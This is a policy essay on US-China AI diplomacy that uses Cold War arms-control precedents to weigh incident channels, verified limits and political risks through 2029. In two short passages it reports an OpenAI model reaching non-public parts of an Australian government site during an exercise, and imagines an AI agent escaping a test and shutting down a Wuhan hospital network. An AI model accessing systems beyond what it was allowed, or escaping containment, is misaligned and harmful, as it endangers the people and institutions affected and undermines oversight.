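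The crisis also helped conclude talks on banning nuclear tests, which had begun in October 1958 and had stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest for outsiders to detect. Each side could detect the other kinds of tests with its own instruments.

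The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer because more countries had to accept it. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made stopping the spread of the bomb look urgent to both superpowers, and each proposed a draft treaty in 1965. But the Soviet Union would not accept any arrangement that gave West Germany a share in control of NATO's nuclear weapons, and the talks progressed only after the United States gave up that idea. Countries without the bomb then bargained over inspections and asked for promises of disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

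SALT I, which restricted each side's missile defenses and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, is the closest precedent for verified limits. It took five years and four months from proposal to signing. President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks in January 1967 and the Soviet Union agreed in mid-1968, but Johnson called off the opening because the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia that August. The talks began almost three years after his proposal and lasted two and a half years.

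Both countries already had satellites that could photograph missile silos and submarine yards, so negotiators didn't have to wait for a new way to check the limits. The two sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Even so, missile technology advanced faster than the talks. The agreement limited launchers but let each side put several warheads on one missile. The United States began deploying such missiles in 1970, while its delegates were still negotiating, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. Kissinger, who managed the negotiations for President Richard Nixon, later said he wished he had thought harder about what those missiles would mean.

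The Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to prevent dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships, which followed each other so closely that a US destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. The delegations first met in October 1971 and finished in only seven months. Naval officers did much of the negotiating. They kept to rules of behavior, such as not aiming guns at each other's ships, and did not try to limit the size of either fleet. Any captain could see whether the other side was following the rules. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review violations.

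### What crises and parity contributed

Crises helped most with agreements that required the two sides to give up little. The hotline didn't limit weapons, and the test ban let both countries keep testing underground. Neither agreement required the two sides to have equal arsenals, since the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963. Collisions at sea helped bring about the naval agreement in roughly the way the Cuban missile crisis had helped bring about the hotline, though more slowly.

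Of the five agreements, only SALT I limited how many weapons the superpowers could have. They began negotiating it when the Soviet Union had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States, which fits the China Books Review essay's argument that serious limits need comparable capabilities. But one success is weak evidence for a general rule, and the satellites and the cost of missile defenses may have mattered as much as equality.

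China still uses the parity argument about nuclear weapons. It has consistently rejected talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If Chinese leaders think about AI in the same way, Niall Ferguson was too hopeful in expecting that being behind would lead them to discuss limits. But a limit on the most advanced AI models would at first bind mainly American companies, so a country that was behind could gain from it, whereas a nuclear cut would take away weapons China already has.

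In some ways, an AI agreement should be harder to reach than the Cold War agreements were. Missiles changed slowly enough that SALT I remained relevant for several years after it was signed, even though it failed to limit multiple warheads. If the leading AI models kept improving at the recent pace measured by Epoch AI's index, they would improve more during a negotiation as long as SALT I's than they did between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3 Codex. Cold War governments also owned the weapons they bargained over, while Washington would need a law or some other way to make private companies obey an AI limit. Passing a law could take as long as negotiating the agreement. Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew they were in a crisis, but officials may take days to discover that an AI program caused a blackout, and longer to find out whose program it was.

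The old cases can also make diplomacy look slower than it is today. Officials now have decades of treaties to copy from, and China and the United States agreed on an AI incident channel within a week of the American proposal.

### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They also restored the military contacts that China had cut off the year before. Two weeks earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by 28 countries and the European Union on the dangers of frontier AI.

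Officials took six months to hold the promised talks. They met in Geneva for one day, May 14, 2024. The meeting had the mismatch between technical experts and diplomats that McGuire describes, and it ended with no joint statement and no date for another round. The two governments did support each other's nonbinding resolutions at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American one on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries develop AI.

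The most substantial result of the Biden years came in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, a year and a day after Woodside. In a 90-minute meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls this a big victory for Biden, after China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. Washington didn't have to change its policy, because Biden had imposed the same rule on the American government in a memorandum the month before. China didn't announce any change to its forces.

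Official talks on AI then lapsed for 28 months, from the meeting in Geneva until September 2026, far longer than the officials had spent negotiating anything. The SALT I talks were similarly delayed after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. In both cases, the governments lost more time by not meeting than they would normally lose negotiating a difficult clause.

### Beijing in May and Washington in September

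When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xiao and colleagues. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared what the two sides published afterward and found a "mutually useful ambiguity." The White House listed practical gains, while Beijing promoted a doctrine of "strategic stability." Both used the phrase but meant different things by it. The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments from Stanford University, were also unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

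The dialogue took four months to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington but had not settled the dates. They met on September 20 at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, and he presented this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had kept export controls on chips out of the talks.

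These were trade talks, with AI added to the agenda. He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of China's economic policy, led the Chinese side with the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Commerce Ministry counted the meeting as the eighth round of economic consultations and said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under that arrangement. The count does not include the earlier AI talks in Geneva. The advantage of using the trade talks was that these officials already met often and had the presidents' attention, but their main business was tariffs. Neither government has said publicly whether AI specialists or military officers will take over.

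Xi arrived in Washington three days later. The governments announced the outcome separately, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Both texts include a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but they differ on three smaller points.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
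| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," but the Chinese government continued to use "AI" in its own text. If the two governments cannot agree on a name, they may well have trouble defining an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for or what a warning would contain.

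ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter as much for AI as the channel if an accident involves a drone or a command system. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the news agency that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

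Within days, officials in both capitals described aims for the talks that were hard to reconcile. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On September 28, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, in Japanese). An incident channel can work despite this disagreement because it needs only two governments, but the disagreement would come up immediately over any limits that other countries would also have to observe.

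### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting with few concrete results, shortly after the new American restrictions on chips. With trade, Iran and Taiwan also on the agenda, the presidents could hardly have negotiated a detailed rule about AI in an hour. They could only have approved one that officials had prepared, or agreed on a principle.

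The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a principle about military AI. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes," but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." The first version is much broader. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would violate the first version but probably not the second. Armies already use some defensive weapons that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and a rule about "any" decision would seem to forbid them.

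The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control." He does not mention armed forces or weapons in this passage, and his wording would also cover civilian AI, so in one sense it is broader than Bessent's. But Xi is urging this, and Xinhua evidently distinguished between what he urged and what the two sides had agreed, because elsewhere in the same account it reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

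Bessent may have presented a general exchange about human control as a firmer commitment. Or Xi may have accepted the military principle in private, and Chinese officials may not have wanted to publish a restriction on their own forces. There is no joint text to settle the matter. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is stronger in this respect because both governments published it. If China used AI to start a large operation without a human decision, Washington could accuse Beijing of breaking a promise that it has not publicly acknowledged making.

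Later on November 19 the two presidents met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and issued a three-way declaration. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, though the Korea Times notes that they gave no date for it. The declaration, which appears in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI. With all three leaders discussing nuclear weapons in person, this was an obvious chance to bring Russia into the 2024 statement. Russia's earlier opposition to similar language may explain why they did not take it.

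### Whether the talks have met and the channel works

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in September that the "next round" of the AI dialogue would be in November. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had given a date. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit doesn't mention a session, and as of December 5, neither government appears to have announced one.

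Washington may consider the summit itself to be the November exchange. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there in November. Officials may also have met without announcing it. But nobody has publicly confirmed that they held the promised round, so the only confirmed session of the new dialogue is the one within the September trade talks. The talks would need at least a second session before anyone could reasonably call them regular.

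There is even less evidence about the incident channel. On November 10 Bessent said the two governments had agreed to establish it. A week later EconoTimes reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is open or has been tested.

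This is not yet a long delay. The Cold War hotline opened 71 days after its signing, and the AI channel will reach 71 days from the White House announcement on December 5, 2026. But the 1963 agreement specified what to build, while the September texts contain one sentence about the AI channel. Deciding when to call is harder than providing the equipment, since the governments could use an ordinary secure telephone line.

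During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government site for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Because the model was American and the site Australian, it is unclear whether the new arrangement would have required Washington to warn Beijing. Chinese officials might stop paying attention if Washington warned them of every such case, but if it waited until a model attacked a Chinese hospital, the warning could come after the damage. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

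A channel also needs someone willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Moscow and Washington also distrusted each other during the Cold War, but they constantly tested their hotline with harmless messages, so each side at least knew that someone was at the other end. American and Chinese officials could test their channel every week, which would give outsiders some evidence that it works.

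### The results so far

| Date and place | Result | Level of cooperation | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | Promise to hold government talks | Regular talks | Led to one round |
| May 2024, Geneva | One day of talks | Regular talks | Lapsed |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A limit, but without verification | Neither government has announced a withdrawal |
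| May 2026, Beijing | Promise to launch a dialogue | Regular talks | Led to the September session |
| September 2026, Washington | SI Dialogue | Regular talks | One confirmed session |
| September 2026, Washington | Channel for AI incidents | Incident channel | Agreed, with no public sign that it is open |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans must take part in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | A limit, but without verification | Missing from the Chinese account |

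Three years after Woodside, the two governments have started the easiest level of cooperation twice and promised the next one. They have not agreed on any shared testing standards, though Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be a step toward common standards, since officials have to know how the other side tests before they can agree on one method. China did not list the subject in its public summary of the dialogue, according to EconoTimes. As far as the public record shows, no official has proposed verified limits in any of these meetings.

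The United States and China probably have common ground on testing. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts and compares the risks and remedies discussed in more than 40 policy documents from the two countries' governments and companies, read in the original languages. It reports strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including worries about AI systems that nobody can explain and systems that fail unpredictably. Documents from both countries also favor consulting many different groups about AI rules and describe AI as a tool for improving safety.

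Unreliable AI systems are a promising subject for officials to discuss because neither side gains from them. American and Chinese hospitals both want to know whether a diagnostic program will fail on unusual patients, and comparing ways to test for this would reveal little of military value. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests, in the EconoTimes report, that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

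The comparison is less useful on harder subjects. A document records what a government or company is willing to say in public, and either can endorse transparency without agreeing to let anyone inspect a model. The American side of the record has also changed, because the Trump administration reversed much of Biden's AI policy. In 2026 the presidents chose a warning channel and human control of weapons, more from fear of accidents and war than from a shared interest in reliable software. The overlap is therefore a better guide to what specialists could work on in the next few meetings than to what the presidents might eventually limit.

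### The latest date for starting

A deadline for reaching an agreement implies an earlier deadline for starting to negotiate. If an agreement has to be working before the window closes, then:

latest starting date = closing date − negotiating time − building time

Building time is the time engineers and inspectors need after the signing to get verification working. If negotiating verified limits takes two and a half years, as it did for SALT I, and building takes another two, a round figure for illustration, the whole process takes four and a half years. Under Kissinger's range, time runs out between May 2028 and May 2033, so the two governments would have to start between November 2023 and November 2028. The earlier date was the month of the Woodside meeting, and the later one is almost two years away.

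Other reasonable assumptions give very different dates.

| Assumption | Total time | Latest start if the window closes in May 2028 | Latest start if it closes in May 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I talks, then two years of building | 4.5 years | November 2023 | November 2028 |
| The same, but counting SALT I from Johnson's proposal | 7 years and 4 months | January 2021 | January 2026 |
| SALT I talks, then five years of building | 7.5 years | November 2020 | November 2025 |
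| SALT I talks, with five years of building at the same time | 5 years | May 2023 | May 2028 |
| SALT I talks, with nothing to build | 2.5 years | November 2025 | November 2030 |
| The 1963 hotline, from detailed proposal to opening | 8.5 months | September 2027 | September 2032 |

Harack and colleagues estimate that it would take five years to build what is needed to verify rules on data centers. If engineers start only after the governments sign an agreement, it is already too late to meet even the 2033 date. If they work during the negotiations, the governments have until May 2028 to begin. Either country can start building now without the other's consent, which would save more time than any plausible speedup of the negotiations.

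Governments can also save time by limiting only what they can already check, as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban did. They could, for example, ban publishing the weights of models with certain dangerous abilities. Officials would still have to agree on which abilities to include and how to test for them, but they would not have to wait for new devices in data centers. Like the test ban, however, such a ban would not limit the most secret work.

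The September agreement on an incident channel is early enough for either end of Kissinger's range, provided the governments open the channel. For verified limits, the closing date matters more than any other figure. If the limits must be working before a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think probable, a four-and-a-half-year process should have started in mid-2023. If automated research arrives in mid-2032, close to Kwa's forecast, the governments have until about the start of 2028 to begin.

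This period would begin only with a negotiation about limits, and the SI Dialogue isn't one yet. If the two governments turned it into one in January 2027 and needed the same four and a half years, the limits would take effect in July 2031, more than three years after the start of Kissinger's range but still within it. An interruption as long as the one after Geneva would delay them until November 2033, six months after the range ends.

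## Political events that could end the talks or revive them

The talks could also stop for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI. A dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could end them in 2027, when a rule on AI would still be useful. A later government could restart them, and rivals have often returned to talks they had broken off.

| Talks | Why they stopped | Stopped | Restarted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
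| US-Soviet talks on medium-range missiles | New American missiles arrived in Europe | November 1983 | March 1985 | 16 months |
| US-China military talks | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | May 1999 | January 2000 | 8 months |
| US-China talks on cybersecurity | Washington charged five Chinese officers with hacking | May 2014 | September 2015, under a new agreement | 16 months |
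| US-China military talks | The Speaker of the House visited Taiwan | August 2022 | November 2023 | 15 months |
| US-China climate talks | The same visit | August 2022 | November 2022 | 3 months |

The two presidents agreed in person to each of the last three restarts, so frequent summits offer some protection. If China suspended the AI talks in January 2027 for as long as it suspended military talks in 2022, they would resume in April 2028, a month before Kissinger's range begins.

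### Taiwan

A dispute over Taiwan is probably the most likely cause of a suspension. On August 5, 2022, two days after Speaker Nancy Pelosi left Taipei, China canceled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate, drugs and crime. In July 2024 it put off further talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to the island. China could easily suspend the AI talks too, because it wouldn't yet lose anything by leaving them. But four months after the 2024 suspension, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, so presidents can sometimes make a narrow agreement even when their officials aren't meeting.

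China nearly used the same tactic in 2026. A Kyodo News report in the Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026), cited unnamed sources as saying that Beijing would call off the September summit if Washington approved new arms sales beforehand. Washington didn't, and the summit went ahead.

ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) describes a $14 billion package of missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defenses for Taiwan that Congress approved in January and Trump has yet to sign. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) said in September that he might hold it back because he and Xi were due to meet twice more that year. That reason for delay disappears after the second meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump could still find another,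 since he has called the arms sales "a very good negotiating chip." But Beijing also learns from each postponement that it can delay arms sales by threatening to cancel a summit.

*Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026), a report from two days before the Shenzhen summit, quotes Arthur Zhin-Sheng Wang, an expert on relations between Taiwan and China. He doesn't consider Taiwan a core issue for the Trump administration. That makes an American provocation less likely, but China was the side that suspended the talks in 2022 and 2024. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence."

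A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would be far worse than a dispute over arms sales. It would almost certainly end any negotiation about limits on AI, though it would make a channel for communicating about incidents more valuable.

### The trade truce

A collapse of the trade truce would threaten the AI talks because the same officials handle both. The truce dates from October 30, 2025, when Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Three weeks earlier, China had tightened its controls on rare earths and Trump had threatened an extra 100% tariff.

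The original truce would have expired on November 10, 2026. China extended its side by two months the day before, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), and Ng gives the new expiry date as January 10, 2027. Until then, China will suspend a 24% tariff on American goods but keep a 10% tariff, according to Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports that China has also paused port fees, export controls on 16 American organizations and measures against 11 companies, while the United States has paused penalties on Chinese shipping and a rule that would extend export controls to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. If the truce ended, the affiliates rule could bring the dispute straight back to technology.

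The truce could also fail over the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers. American courts ruled them invalid, and his administration plans to replace them under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. China's tariff commission has said it will watch what Washington does and adjust its own tariffs, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* (2026). Beijing might therefore see a replacement that American officials regard as routine as a new attack.

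Trump and Xi did not decide in Shenzhen whether to extend the trade truce. AsiaOne reported that they would apparently decide at their Miami meeting, less than four weeks before the truce expires. If it lapses, the damage might not last, since they repaired the October 2025 rupture in only three weeks. But trade officials have little time for AI while tariffs are rising.

### The Huang affair

In one hypothetical scenario, the chief executive of a US chipmaker resigns after reports about his personal conduct, including an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of a Singapore company that bought the chipmaker's products. She is suspected of having ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that she is a Chinese agent, and the chipmaker reinstates him later that month.

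The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke thought the scandal had ended the already faint hopes for talks on AI safety. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected tighter chip controls but thought the dialogue would continue. The Shenzhen summit went ahead a week later, and Bessent said afterward that the spying allegations had not come up. But neither government has confirmed the technical discussions that MacCarthy expected before the summit, so it is too early to say whether he was right about the dialogue.

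The affair has had a clearer effect on Congress. House investigators questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, and on December 3 he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that." Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had obeyed the export controls. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

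On the day of the hearing, Scott agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If Trump signed the defense bill by the end of December, the ban would last until at least mid-2028.

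Until then, Trump could not offer those chips in exchange for Chinese restraint. People who distrust "chips for safety" would see this as an advantage. The bills alone are unlikely to make China leave the talks, because Beijing had denounced the plan to add them in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*) and its officials still came to the AI talks in September.

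### Cyberattacks and secret programs

Washington would hold Beijing responsible if a Chinese intelligence agency used AI to break into an American power company. Even if the attacker were a criminal in another country using a downloaded Chinese model, Washington might blame the company that published the model, or the Chinese government for allowing its release.

That second case is becoming more likely. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Bessent was already citing attacks that used Chinese models as a reason for the United States to stay ahead. Nvidia had been a leading defender of open-weight models in Washington, and MacCarthy expects its troubles to revive the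 debate about banning Chinese open-weight models. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using these models, but it would not stop criminals, and Beijing would resent it.

Accusations of hacking have both ended talks and led to better ones. When Washington charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, China immediately suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity. By September 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions, and Xi agreed in Washington that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The two sides also set up a new dialogue on cybercrime with a hotline. In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. Trump still went to Beijing six months later, but he would find it much harder to make such a trip after an attack that killed Americans.

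Criminals who threaten both countries could give the talks a common purpose. The United States and China have worked together against drug traffickers, for example, and resumed that work in November 2023 after the suspension over Taiwan. But governments don't always agree on who counts as a criminal. In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of its AI tools, and the FBI blamed North Korea, China's ally. It would be easier to start by cooperating against fraud gangs that no government backs.

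The discovery of a secret government AI program could do more lasting harm, because it would cast doubt on everything that government had said in the talks. The two governments have not agreed to limit AI development, so such a program would not break any agreement today. If they did agree to limits, a secret program could destroy the deal, though a Soviet case suggests that it might not. In 1989 a defector revealed that Moscow was running a huge biological weapons program in violation of a 1972 treaty, which did not provide for inspections. American and British leaders raised the program with Mikhail Gorbachev in private and kept negotiating, and Washington and Moscow signed a major treaty on nuclear missiles in 1991. Today's leaders would have less reason to keep such a discovery private, unless they valued the relationship between the United States and China as much as their predecessors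 valued Gorbachev's reforms.

An open state program might have more mixed effects. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. A government that ran its country's frontier research could carry out an agreement without first having to bring private companies under control. But Beijing would have good reason to see such a program as a bid for military dominance. Ordinary corporate secrecy can cause the same suspicion. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Chinese officials had no way to tell how much of the reason was safety and how much was advantage.

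### Whether an accident would help

The Chernobyl disaster is a closer parallel than the Cuban missile crisis, which people usually cite to support the hope that a frightening accident would bring the two governments together. After the reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, Soviet officials said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments then negotiated a convention requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross a border, and adopted it on September 26, five months after the explosion. Both superpowers signed the convention, which is in effect an incident channel for nuclear power. The Soviet Union had been the main victim of its own reactor, so nobody could mistake the explosion for an attack, and it gave up little by promising to warn others.

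In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington blamed an outdated map, but many people in China didn't believe the bombing was an accident. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for almost a week, and China suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. The coronavirus pandemic also drove the two countries apart, though it badly harmed both. They argued over where the virus had come from and whether China had hidden the first outbreak, and in July 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization.

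An AI accident could easily resemble the 1999 US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, because outsiders would have trouble telling a mistake from an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital network in Wuhan. If the US government calls Beijing within the hour, names the company and shares its records, Chinese officials may conclude that both countries need better containment. They will ask why nobody called, and whether it was really a test, if Chinese engineers have to trace the agent themselves a week later.

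On this evidence, an accident is most likely to help if the country that caused it is also its main victim, or at least admits fault quickly. That supports Kelly and colleagues' view that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The same evidence gives less support to the idea that an accident would lead to verified limits. The convention that followed Chernobyl relies on governments to report their own accidents and doesn't restrict what kind of reactor anyone can build.

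### American voters and the new Congress

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but the September agreement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter rules. Opponents of stricter rules usually reply that China would not slow down. An agreement that also bound China would answer that objection, so public concern could give a president a reason to seek one.

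Public pressure might not be enough to save the talks. In June 1982 perhaps a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, yet the US-Soviet missile talks broke down the next year. They resumed in 1985, as Gorbachev came to power, and produced a treaty in 1987.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will be able to take up several bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the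 government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A law of this kind would give Washington the power it now lacks to make American companies keep an agreement. The evaluators could also become the technical experts both governments need for common tests. But Trump opposes strong regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, so even if Trump signed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, within weeks of his leaving office.

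Democrats who want stricter AI rules may also be tough on China. The party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supports the chip restrictions in the defense bill, and Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to Beijing, wants a complete ban on sales of advanced chips. The new Congress could therefore make it harder to reach an agreement with Beijing, although it could also make one easier to enforce at home.

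The Senate would also have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds vote. President Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers, in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, but both countries largely observed its limits for several years. A president can avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

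### China's own rules

Chinese regulation of AI has long concentrated on the content AI systems produce, especially about politics. MacCarthy thinks Beijing now seems ready to address cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control as well. His evidence is a November report on frontier AI from a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international group affiliated with China's main internet regulator. The report describes and assesses the risks much as Western reports do.

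Domestic rules could make an agreement easier for China to accept. If China already required its companies to test models for help with biological weapons, promising Washington the same tests would add little burden, and China could continue them if the talks were suspended. A committee's report is far from a binding rule, though, and a rule that covered only public chatbots in China would do little about the open-weight models that Chinese companies release worldwide. Requiring tests of those models before release would be much better evidence that Beijing was willing to restrain its industry.

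### The calendar to January 2029

| Date | Event | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, with a fourth Trump-Xi meeting | Extension of the truce, tariff cuts, further AI talks |
| Early January 2027 | New Congress takes office | Hearings, frontier AI bills, pressure over chips and Taiwan |
| January 10, 2027 | Trade truce expires | Return of suspended tariffs and controls |
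| Fall 2027 | Chinese Communist Party congress | Xi's position and the choice of other leaders |
| January 2028 | Taiwan's presidential election | Chinese pressure on the island |
| November 2028 | American presidential election | Campaign promises about China and AI |
| January 20, 2029 | Trump's term ends | A new president may keep or drop his agreements |

Trump and Xi could reduce two of the risks in Miami by extending the truce and agreeing on their next meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as tests of the improved relationship. All three come up again within weeks of the summit.

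Chinese officials will probably avoid visible concessions to Washington in the months before the party congress and may have more freedom to make them afterward. In 2022 Xi agreed to restore the climate talks about three weeks after the congress that gave him a third term as party leader. The most promising time for hard bargaining may run from late 2027 until mid-2028, when the American election campaign begins to dominate politics, although Taiwan holds an election during that period.

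The relationship also depends heavily on the two presidents. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." If the two countries began negotiating verified limits in January 2027 and took as long as the SALT I negotiators did, they would finish in July 2029, six months into another US president's term. SALT I survived a change of president, but the AI talks that Biden began did not.
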